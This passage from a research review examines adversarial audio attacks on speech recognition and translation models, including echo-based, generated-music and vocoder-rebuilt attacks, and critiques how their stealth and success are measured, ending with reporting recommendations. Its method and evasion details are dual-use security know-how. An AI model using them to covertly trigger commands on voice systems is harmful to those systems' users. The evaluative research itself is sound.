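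The formula does not compare the result with the original recording, and the choice of comparison makes a large difference. Suppose the recording is a single click with a height of 10, the real response is $(1, 0.5, 0.25)$, and the attacker changes it to $(1, 0.4, 0.35)$.

| Version | Samples | SNR against the original | SNR against the natural echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 0, 0 | – | – |
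| Natural echo | 10, 5, 2.5 | 5.1 dB | – |
| Altered echo | 10, 4, 3.5 | 5.5 dB | 18.2 dB |

The attack scores slightly better than a natural echo when each is compared with the original audio, so we can learn almost nothing about the attacker's changes from its low score. Comparing the attack with the natural echo instead counts only those changes as noise.

The real results follow the same pattern. These are the success rates and the scores against naturally reverberated speech:

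| Task | Success | SNR | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 0.99 | 30.3 dB | 3.57 |
| Speaker identification | 0.97 | 29.1 dB | 3.82 |
| Speech recognition | 0.95 | 18.7 dB | 3.11 |

Measured against the original recordings, every SNR was below −4 dB and every PESQ score was below 1.90. Chen, Lu and colleagues found similarly poor scores for the natural echoes, so reverberation itself caused most of the apparent damage. An SNR this low does not necessarily mean that the speech sounded terrible. If an echo delays a waveform until its samples no longer match the original's, the difference between the two waveforms has about twice the power of either one, which gives an SNR of about −3 dB.

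In the listening test, the equal error rate for the altered echoes was 0.37, closer to guessing than for any of the other attacks. The paper's introduction gives 0.33 instead, without explanation.

### Whether the trade-off is gone

The case for saying so rests mainly on the listeners. An attacker in a café or a living room doesn't need the audience to think that a recording is free of echo. It only has to sound ordinary, which is the third of the four standards of imperceptibility, and the SNR against the original has no bearing on that. The advantage was largest when the attack also had to get through Dompteur's filter:

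| Attack | What listeners compared it with | Equal error rate | Equal error rate, adapted to Dompteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked noise | Original recordings | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Altered echo | Naturally reverberated recordings | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Even under a filter strict enough to damage normal recognition, the adapted echo attack kept success rates above 0.80.

However, the comparison is seriously flawed because, as the second column of the table shows, listeners judged masked noise against clean recordings but judged the altered echoes against recordings that already had an echo. They never had to decide whether an echo belonged in the recording. Masked noise might also have scored better than 0.28 if the researchers had added it to reverberated speech, because echoes fill some of the pauses in which people notice noise.

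The mathematics points the same way. Because convolution distributes over addition,

$$x*r' \;=\; \underbrace{x*r}_{\text{new carrier}} \;+\; \underbrace{x*(r'-r)}_{\text{perturbation}}$$

The same holds for each piece of an *AdvReverb* recording, apart from the blending at the joins. The attack therefore adds an ordinary perturbation to a carrier that already contains an echo. The SNR of 18.7 dB is the ratio between the two parts on the right, and the last term in the search formula measures the size of the second part.

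This perturbation consists of faint, delayed copies of the speech, so it grows and fades with the voice and disappears soon after the speaker stops. A hiss of the same power would continue through the pauses. This difference probably explains much of the better listening result.

This attack also has a trade-off between success and sound quality. Its success rate rose as the researchers reduced the weight on naturalness. When they lengthened the altered responses from 0.05 to 0.30 seconds, success again rose to nearly 100% and PESQ fell. Starting from a room with less echo gave slightly better success but worse sound.

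The word "overcomes" is therefore too strong. The trade-off curve describes a fixed carrier, and *AdvReverb* changes the carrier, which can shift the curve in the attacker's favour without removing the trade-off. The shift is still useful if listeners will accept an echo, but it would be less useful for an audiobook recorded in a studio, where an echo might be the first thing people noticed.

*ClearMask* (2025) adds reverberation to a person's speech to make the voice harder for others to clone. Like AudioShield's users, the speaker doesn't need to hide the change.

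The filter test also needs some caution because Chen, Lu and colleagues apparently placed the filter in front of systems trained on ordinary audio, whereas Eisenhofer and colleagues retrained theirs. As the filter became stricter, both systems became too inaccurate to use even without an attack: the keyword software's accuracy fell below 20% and the speech recogniser's word error rate rose above 50%. The echo attack has not been tested on a retrained recogniser, which could cope with a stricter filter.

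### Success on files only

*AdvReverb* reports success rates of 0.95 to 0.99 for audio files, although it describes a threat from loudspeakers. The clips that Chen, Lu and colleagues call "over-the-air samples" are recordings convolved by computer with a room response. The researchers used a real loudspeaker only for the listening test with human listeners.

Real playback would add a second room. With $h$ for the response of the room where the attack takes place, the microphone would receive

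$$x * r' * h$$

plus background noise. The search never included $h$, so an echo tuned to produce the target phrase on its own might fail once another echo followed it. Chen, Lu and colleagues note that their altered responses differ from real ones mainly in the late, faint part of the echo. They think that this part contributes most to the attack's success, and it may also be the easiest part for another room to disturb.

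One of their own experiments suggests that this is a real weakness. They tested a detector that passes each clip through four random room responses, adds noise to its silences, and checks how much the software's output changes. Clean speech should give a fairly stable result. The chance that the detector would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean clip was between 0.91 and 0.95 for the three tasks. The extra echoes and noise must have changed the output far more for the attacks than for ordinary speech.

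When the attacker included the same processing in the search, the detector's score fell to between 0.55 and 0.73, and the attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time. This version would probably work better in a real room. But Chen, Lu and colleagues report no sound quality or listening results for it, so nobody knows whether an echo attack can still work and sound natural when a second room adds its own echo.

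Studies in this field often leave out important acoustic factors. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the difficulty of moving digital tests into the physical world.

### Music composed for the attack

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did test their disguised attack over the air in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. Speech translation software turns speech in one language into text or speech in another. The researchers noticed that it also outputs a sentence when given music that contains no speech, and wondered whether they could choose that sentence.

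They used a music generator that begins with random noise and gradually shapes it to fit a written description, a set of chords and a beat. In simplified form, the attack solves

$$\min_{z,\theta}\ \ell\big(f(G_\theta(z)),\,y\big)$$

Here $G_\theta(z)$ is the piece that the generator $G$ makes from starting noise $z$, and $\theta$ is the parts of the generator that handle chords and beat. The search adjusts those parts until the software translates the music as a phrase such as "Are you insane?". The full version also penalises changes to the starting noise, apparently so that the generator still produces something like normal music.

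Like Torp and colleagues' generated sounds, the music has no original to compare it with, so it has no SNR. The attacker also has no reason to keep it quiet. The closest thing to a noise limit is that people must accept the result as music.

The same paper tested ordinary perturbations on recorded speech and found the usual trade-off between sound quality and success. With English as the target language, tightening the cap on the perturbation twice raised the PESQ score from 1.1 to 1.4 and then 2.4, but reduced successes from 59 to 52 and then 32 out of 60. Generated music succeeded with 9 of 10 phrases in English and 6 to 10 of 10 in five other languages, all with direct input.

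The music also withstood most kinds of processing better than the perturbations did. MP3 compression reduced the music's successes from 9 to 8 out of 10 and the perturbations' from 52 to 27 out of 60. Storing the audio at a coarser resolution harmed both, reducing the music to 4 successes and the perturbations to 12. Ten pieces of music are too few to measure the difference well, but Torp and colleagues found a similar advantage for generated sounds.

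To make the music more robust for the over-the-air test, Liu, Wu and colleagues added recorded room responses, other people's speech and faint noise during the search. They played it in a small room through a consumer loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone and a phone. Against the Seamless translation model, 31 of 60 plays succeeded in English through the microphone and 28 of 60 through the phone. Across all the languages and devices and both models they tested, a little over half the plays succeeded.

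Those plays are not independent, because each set of 60 came from only six pieces of music. A rate of 50% could mean that every piece worked half the time or that three pieces always worked and three never did. The second case would be much better for the attacker, who could test the pieces beforehand and keep the ones that worked.

The criterion for success was also looser here than in most attacks on speech recognisers. The translation only had to be close in meaning to the target, according to two automatic measures, so "You revolt me" could count as a match for "You make me sick". This is reasonable for an attacker who wants to insult a conference speaker's audience, but too lenient for a voice command. The figure of about 50% can't be compared with Yakura and Sakuma's results, which required exact matches.

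It is also unclear how suspicious the music sounded. Twenty people rated it on a five-point scale, where 1 meant they wanted to turn it off immediately and 5 meant it had no noticeable effect on them. The music scored well and did better than white noise of the same energy, as almost any music would. But the scale measures annoyance, and a listener can enjoy a techno track and still wonder why it is playing during a speech. The researchers did not ask whether anyone heard hidden words, and they give no separate ratings for the pieces made to survive playback.

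### Speech rebuilt from altered features

A third disguise is speech itself. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* rebuilds a voice from altered speech features, much as AudioShield does:

$$x' = V\big(E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $V$ is the vocoder (the network that generates the waveform), and a cap limits the size of $\delta$ relative to the features. Because the vocoder was trained to produce speech, its output tends to sound like a voice even after the change.

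The attack is untargeted, so its search only has to make the correct transcript less likely on a small version of Whisper. On audio files, the attack raised Whisper's word error rate from 4.75% to 75.43%, while speech quality fell slightly, from 3.71 to 3.53 on the NISQA scale.

Ten volunteers heard no difference in 86% of the pairs that contained an original clip and its altered version. When they heard altered clips alone, they noticed no distortion in 92% of them. They transcribed the altered speech with a word error rate of 5.47%, while Whisper got most of the words wrong.

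At face value, this result is stronger than *AdvReverb*'s, because listeners had the original for comparison and still usually missed the change. However, the paper reports no control figures for pairs of identical clips or for unaltered clips heard alone, and no equal error rate to compare with *AdvReverb*'s.

Changing features instead of samples did not remove the trade-off, since larger changes raised the word error rate but made the speech sound worse. The attack did become more resistant to defences against added noise. One such defence, AudioPure, cleans the recording before recognition. It cut the word error rate from 61% to 8% for a standard added perturbation, but only from 75% to 71% for the rebuilt speech.

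The attack also seems to have lost little effectiveness when played aloud, even though the search included no simulated rooms. In the smartphone test, the word error rate was 78.23% under attack and 7.45% for clean speech. The rate under attack was about as high as on files, although the playback test used different recordings. All the recordings came from one indoor setting, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. The paper presents the test as initial evidence and leaves other rooms, distances and noise levels for later work.

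The features may be part of the reason. They describe broad properties of speech, which must survive a room's acoustics for people to understand each other, whereas a perturbation tuned to individual samples need not survive them. The attack's goal may matter just as much. A targeted attack fails if an echo spoils the hidden command, but an untargeted attack still succeeds if the echo turns one wrong transcript into another.

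Playing an untargeted attack with ordinary added noise in the same room would have helped to separate these explanations. Playing speech that had gone through the encoder and vocoder without an attack could also have shown whether the rebuilding itself makes speech harder to recognise after playback. On files this effect was small. When the researchers removed the part of the search that attacks the recogniser, the word error rate was only 6.6%.

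## How evaluators can compare attacks fairly

A disguised echo, a generated tune and a faint hiss can all mislead speech recognition software, but they differ in how often they succeed and how much people notice them. An evaluator can rank these attacks by comparing audibility at a fixed success rate, comparing success rates at a fixed level of audibility, plotting the trade-off curve, or combining both measures in one score. The choice of method can change which attack ranks first.

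### Four ways to compare two attacks

Holding success fixed suits an evaluator who knows how reliable an attack has to be. *AdvReverb* did this by comparing attacks at 95% success. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* used the same approach to measure the value of temporal masking, the brief hiding of quiet sounds just before and after a loud one. The researchers attacked software that removes noise from speech, with and without accounting for temporal masking, and adjusted the limit on the perturbation until both versions did about the same damage. The perturbation could stay 12 decibels below the masking thresholds with temporal masking, but only 8.4 decibels below without it. This is a gain of 3.6 decibels, at least for the one recording and one model they tried.

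When evaluators compare how quiet attacks are at a chosen success rate, the result holds only at that rate. An attack that never reaches the rate cannot be included in the comparison, even if it is by far the quietest.

Comparing attacks at a fixed level of audibility suits settings where people tolerate only limited noise. However, audibility is hard to measure, and a minimum signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can exclude a masked perturbation that nobody hears. The audibility limit also has to reveal differences between attacks, because all of them may succeed if it is very loose and fail if it is very strict.

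Plotting attack success against audibility lets evaluators compare attacks without choosing a level of audibility in advance. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) varied the volume of misleading words added to video soundtracks and measured the effect on models that answer questions about what the videos show. The loudest setting gave the strongest attack on visual questions. But Whisper, which stood in for a listener, transcribed 92% of the added words at that setting, compared with 51% at the quietest. Adding the words later in the clip also strengthened the attack, with almost no change in loudness, so a curve that varies only the volume can miss better attacks.

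Curves take more work, since every point needs new searches, new plays and new listeners. They may also cross, as in this invented example:

| Required success rate | Listeners who notice attack A | Listeners who notice attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 42% | 20% |
| 75% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% | 48% | 80% |

Attack B is much harder to notice than attack A when both must work half the time, but A is harder to notice when both must work every time. Which attack does better also depends on the limit if evaluators fix audibility and compare success rates. If at most 20% of listeners are allowed to notice, B works half the time and A never meets the limit. If the limit is 48%, A always works and B works less than three-quarters of the time.

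A single score ranks attacks but may not show why one ranks higher. Scionis and colleagues summarise an attack on an image classifier by the area under its curve, which amounts to an average over a range of perturbation sizes. If the invented attacks are scored with a similar average, the winner depends on the range. Over all four rows, an average of 43.75% of listeners notice A and 40.5% notice B, so B looks better. Without the 25% row, the averages are 45% for A and 50% for B, so A looks better.

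*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* instead divides an attack's success by its loss of sound quality:

$$\text{score}=\frac{m}{8-s}$$

Here $m$ is the share of attempts that fool the speaker identification software, and $s$ is a quality rating from 1 to 7, where 7 is best. An attack that works 90% of the time with a quality rating of 2 gets a combined score of 0.15, the same as one that works 30% of the time with a rating of 6, although no attacker would consider the two interchangeable. The effect of a one-point improvement in quality also varies, because going from 6 to 7 doubles the combined score, while going from 1 to 2 raises it by only a sixth.

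### Counting replays

A combined score is more useful if it measures something the attacker wants, such as getting a command through before anyone notices. The following illustrative model uses two settings from the invented table. Attack A works every time and 48% of listeners notice it, much like Yakura and Sakuma's "ok google" clips. Attack B works half the time and 20% of listeners notice it.

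On each play, the attack succeeds with probability $p$ and somebody notices with probability $q$. The attacker stops after a success or once somebody notices, and otherwise plays the file again. If the plays are independent, and noticing does not depend on success, the chance $V$ of an unnoticed success satisfies

$$V=p(1-q)+(1-p)(1-q)V$$

The first term is the chance of an unnoticed success on this play. The second is the chance that the play fails without anyone noticing, which puts the attacker back at the start. Solving for $V$ gives

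$$V=\frac{p(1-q)}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}$$

| Plays allowed | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Unlimited | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Replaying attack A doesn't help because it never fails. Attack B is less successful than A on a single play but more successful when the attacker can try twice.

The ranking also depends on what the attacker is trying to avoid. If the command unlocks a door, the attacker may not care whether somebody notices the successful play. The numerator then loses the factor $1-q$, and with unlimited replays A scores 1 and B scores 0.83.

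### When plays are not independent

Differences between rooms reduce the benefit of replays here too. If B always works in half of all rooms and never works in the rest, its chance of an unnoticed success is 0.8 where it works and zero elsewhere. The average is 0.40 however many times the attacker replays it, so A is again better.

Real attacks can come close to this all-or-nothing pattern. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, two files worked every time they were played in the office, although only 8.4% of all plays there succeeded. If every file had the same 8.4% chance of working on each of ten independent plays, the probability that a given file would work all ten times would be about 2 in 100 billion, so the files must have differed greatly in how reliably they worked. Replaying a bad file would achieve little, and an attacker who could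 identify the good files beforehand would hardly need replays.

The chance that a listener notices an attack can also change from play to play. A person who misses a hiss the first time may not be paying attention and may miss it again, which would help B. But repetition can also attract attention. If the chance of noticing B doubled with each play, from 20% to 40% and then 80%, B would score 0.53 over three plays, barely above A.

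The plays that succeed may also be the ones people notice, because a quiet room makes the perturbation clearer to both the recogniser and listeners. In the extreme case, where people notice B only on plays that succeed, its score on one play falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

### An empty room, a shared office and an inspector

In an empty room, nobody can notice the attack, so $q$ is zero and success rate is the only useful comparison. If plays are independent and the attacker can replay the audio without limit, both attacks eventually succeed, but A needs only one play.

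In a shared office, $q$ is the chance that anyone notices, which rises with the number of people. With five people who react independently, somebody notices A 96% of the time and B 67% of the time. The chance of an unnoticed success on one play is 4% for A and 16% for B, so B does better even without replays.

The evaluator still has to decide what counts as noticing. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) asked listeners to classify clips played through loudspeakers. They labelled the attacks normal audio in about 13% of answers, noise in 72% and background speech in 15%. Even after a second hearing, they recognised fewer than 4% of the commands. Based on these results, $q$ could be 0.87 if any noise gives the attack away, 0.15 if only speech does, or less than 0.04 if people have to understand the command. In an office where people are used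 to noisy loudspeakers, 0.87 is probably far too high.

An inspector who checks audio files before a transcription service receives them is much harder to fool. The inspector can wear headphones, replay difficult passages and perhaps compare the file with the original. In the same study, listeners who tried to write down the hidden commands had a word error rate of 94.5% with loudspeakers and 72.4% with headphones, so a test with loudspeakers would underestimate what the inspector could hear.

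The relevant success rate also changes from playback to direct input, because the file goes straight to the recogniser. An attacker with a copy of the recogniser could check that the file works before submitting it. Both attacks would then have a success rate near 100%, and the better one would be whichever an attentive listener or the inspector's software was less likely to detect.

### Averages and worst cases

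Researchers usually report an average because it shows how well a method works in general, and one lucky file has little effect on it. A defender may care more about the worst case. An attack that succeeds on 10% of plays across ten rooms might work occasionally in all of them or every time in one. The average would not show the greater risk to a voice-controlled lock in that one room.

Success rates can vary especially widely for quiet attacks. In *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, they ranged from 98.5% to 100% at the strongest setting and from 53.3% to 95.5% at the weakest, where the average was 83.8%. A defender who planned for that average would underestimate the most successful case at that setting by almost 12 percentage points.

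Different attacks may also succeed on different recordings. Suppose one attack works on 60 of 100 recordings and another works on 50, with 20 in common. A paper about the better attack would report 60%, but an attacker who could use both would succeed on 90 recordings. An attack frontier like the one Scionis and colleagues use would include all 90.

Finding the worst room is harder because, as Schönherr and colleagues found, reverberation time does not reliably identify it. The worst-case success rate also depends on how many files and rooms the evaluator tests, since adding more can raise the maximum but never lower it. The figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of files, rooms and attacks tested.

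### One audibility limit in many conditions

The denoising study shows how an evaluator can hold audibility fixed while the surroundings change. The researchers tried to make the output of four open-source models unintelligible. They kept the perturbation 12 decibels below the masking thresholds while varying the background noise from strong to almost none, with and without echoes. Noise and echoes raise the thresholds, so a fixed margin allows a more powerful perturbation. A fixed SNR would have limited the perturbation's power relative to the speech, so its audibility would have varied with the surroundings.

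One evaluation tested each combination of model and surroundings on 20 recordings and gave every attack about an hour of computing time. That allowed 5,000 to 20,000 search steps, depending on the model's speed. Repeating the test in one setting with 5,000 steps for every model produced the same ranking, so the choice between equal time and equal steps did not affect the ranking there.

Three models produced gibberish in every setting. The fourth, Full-SubNet+, resisted the attack better, but mainly because its gradients became so large that the attack's search broke down. Another kind of search might work better against it.

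The researchers had to reduce the margin from 12 to 6 decibels for simulated playback, and this left a slight crackle in the speech. The results therefore do not show how much playback would lower the success rate at equal audibility. The attacker also knew the room's impulse response, and the study did not use a real loudspeaker, whose distortion might weaken the attack further.

The researchers also tried margins of 8, 12 and 16 decibels. With direct input, the margin mattered most in recordings with little noise or echo. In simulated playback, relaxing the limit hardly strengthened the attack. They do not know whether this was because of their search or because the room smoothed the perturbation. One playback search did not finish within three hours, and they counted it as having no effect instead of leaving it out.

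Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took an ABX test and were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. But the test clips used the strict 16-decibel margin and did not include the simulated playback attacks. The test therefore supports the claim of imperceptibility only for a quieter attack than the one in the main results, and it did not measure whether people would notice the crackle.

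### What published evaluations leave out

Many papers give too little information for any of these comparisons. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reviews attacks on speech recognition and records whether each had a listening survey and an SNR. Of the 33 entries to which these measures apply, 18 have no survey and 19 have no SNR.

The SNRs in the review range from −45 to about 37 dB, partly because they mix different scales. Carlini and Wagner's figures are negative because they give the perturbation's level relative to the carrier's. The review also lists a physical attack, evidently from *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, with an SNR of 24.1 to 27.9 dB, but those are the paper's averages for direct input. Ranking over-the-air attacks by the review's SNRs would therefore place this one far too high.

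Papers also often omit running times. *The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) lists 18 attacks in a table, and 13 of the papers describing them gave no running time. The omission matters less for two of the 13, whose attacks exploit microphone hardware. The review proposes comparing attacks by distance, acoustic surroundings and equipment, and treats an attack that depends on particular equipment as weaker.

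*Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), another review, calls human perception the most direct measure of imperceptibility. But a listening test measures only what listeners are asked to judge. *AS2T* (2022), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, asked people whether two clips came from the same speaker. They said yes for 42.1% of pairs that included the weakest attack and 45.2% of pairs without an attack. The attack evidently preserved the voice well, but a listener could hear an obvious hiss and still say the speaker was the same.

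Newer work still has these gaps. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested its attacks only offline on public speech recordings and involved no human subjects, so it provides no evidence on whether the attacks work when played aloud or whether people notice them. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* included both playback tests and tests with people, but its playback tests covered only one indoor setting. Liu and colleagues' study of speech translation lists its playback and recording devices and publishes the wording of its rating scale, which makes the tests easier to repeat.

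The 2021 review found that physical tests mostly took place in rooms and offices where conditions hardly changed, and called for tests in cars and on streets. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) still found that benchmarks in its field routinely left out background noise, compression and differences between devices. Most papers also used their own test procedures. The survey describes ASVspoof 5, a shared test of voice authentication, as a step forward because it includes adversarial attacks and scores the authentication software together with its defences.

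Voice assistants that can take actions need broader tests. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that benchmarks usually test sound robustness, memory, tool use and other parts separately. They recommend testing the final system on the actual device, because compressing a model or its audio can change how an attack behaves. They also want evaluators to separate what the system recognized from what it did. For example, an attack succeeds only partially if the assistant transcribes "open the door" exactly but refuses to open it.

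A common benchmark can also expose mistakes in the attacks. When *AttackBench* compared 102 attacks on image classifiers, it found five programming errors and inconsistent results from different versions of the same attack. The benchmark also gives every attack the same amount of computation, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). An audio benchmark could do the same, but it would also need shared carriers, target phrases, rooms and listening tests.

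### What to report

Until such a benchmark exists, authors can make their results much easier to compare by stating seven things:

| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | Exact match, error rate or similar meaning, and how many plays have to work | A roughly correct phrase counts the same as a working command |
| Attempts | All files tried, including failed searches, and the plays per file | Readers mistake the best files for typical ones |
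| Rooms and devices | Distance, room, loudspeaker, microphone and audio processing, with separate results for each set-up | One favourable room hides failures elsewhere, or the average hides a dangerous room |
| Playback level | Volume at a stated distance, and the level of background noise | Louder playback looks like a better perturbation |
| SNR reference | The exact carrier, and whether the measurement comes before or after playback | An echo attack can score below −4 dB or close to 19 dB |
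| Listening question | The wording, the equipment, whether listeners had the original, and results for clean audio | A hidden command passes for an inaudible perturbation |
| Computation | Passes through the model, running time and hardware | A longer search looks like a better method |

A single signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) may not be enough for an over-the-air attack, because the sound near the loudspeaker can differ from the sound at the victim's microphone. Cullen and colleagues propose a "dual-form" SNR that separates how hard an attack is to notice at its source from how well it works on the victim's device. In more than eight million evaluations, they found that taking acoustics into account raised the word error rates of Whisper and wav2vec by up to 94.5% in relative terms.

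Most items on the list take only a few sentences to report. Listening tests and additional rooms require more work, but researchers could make better use of their existing tests by publishing the result of every play, labelled by file, room and device. Readers could then calculate the success rate that matters to them, check whether replays help, and find the room where the attack succeeds least often.
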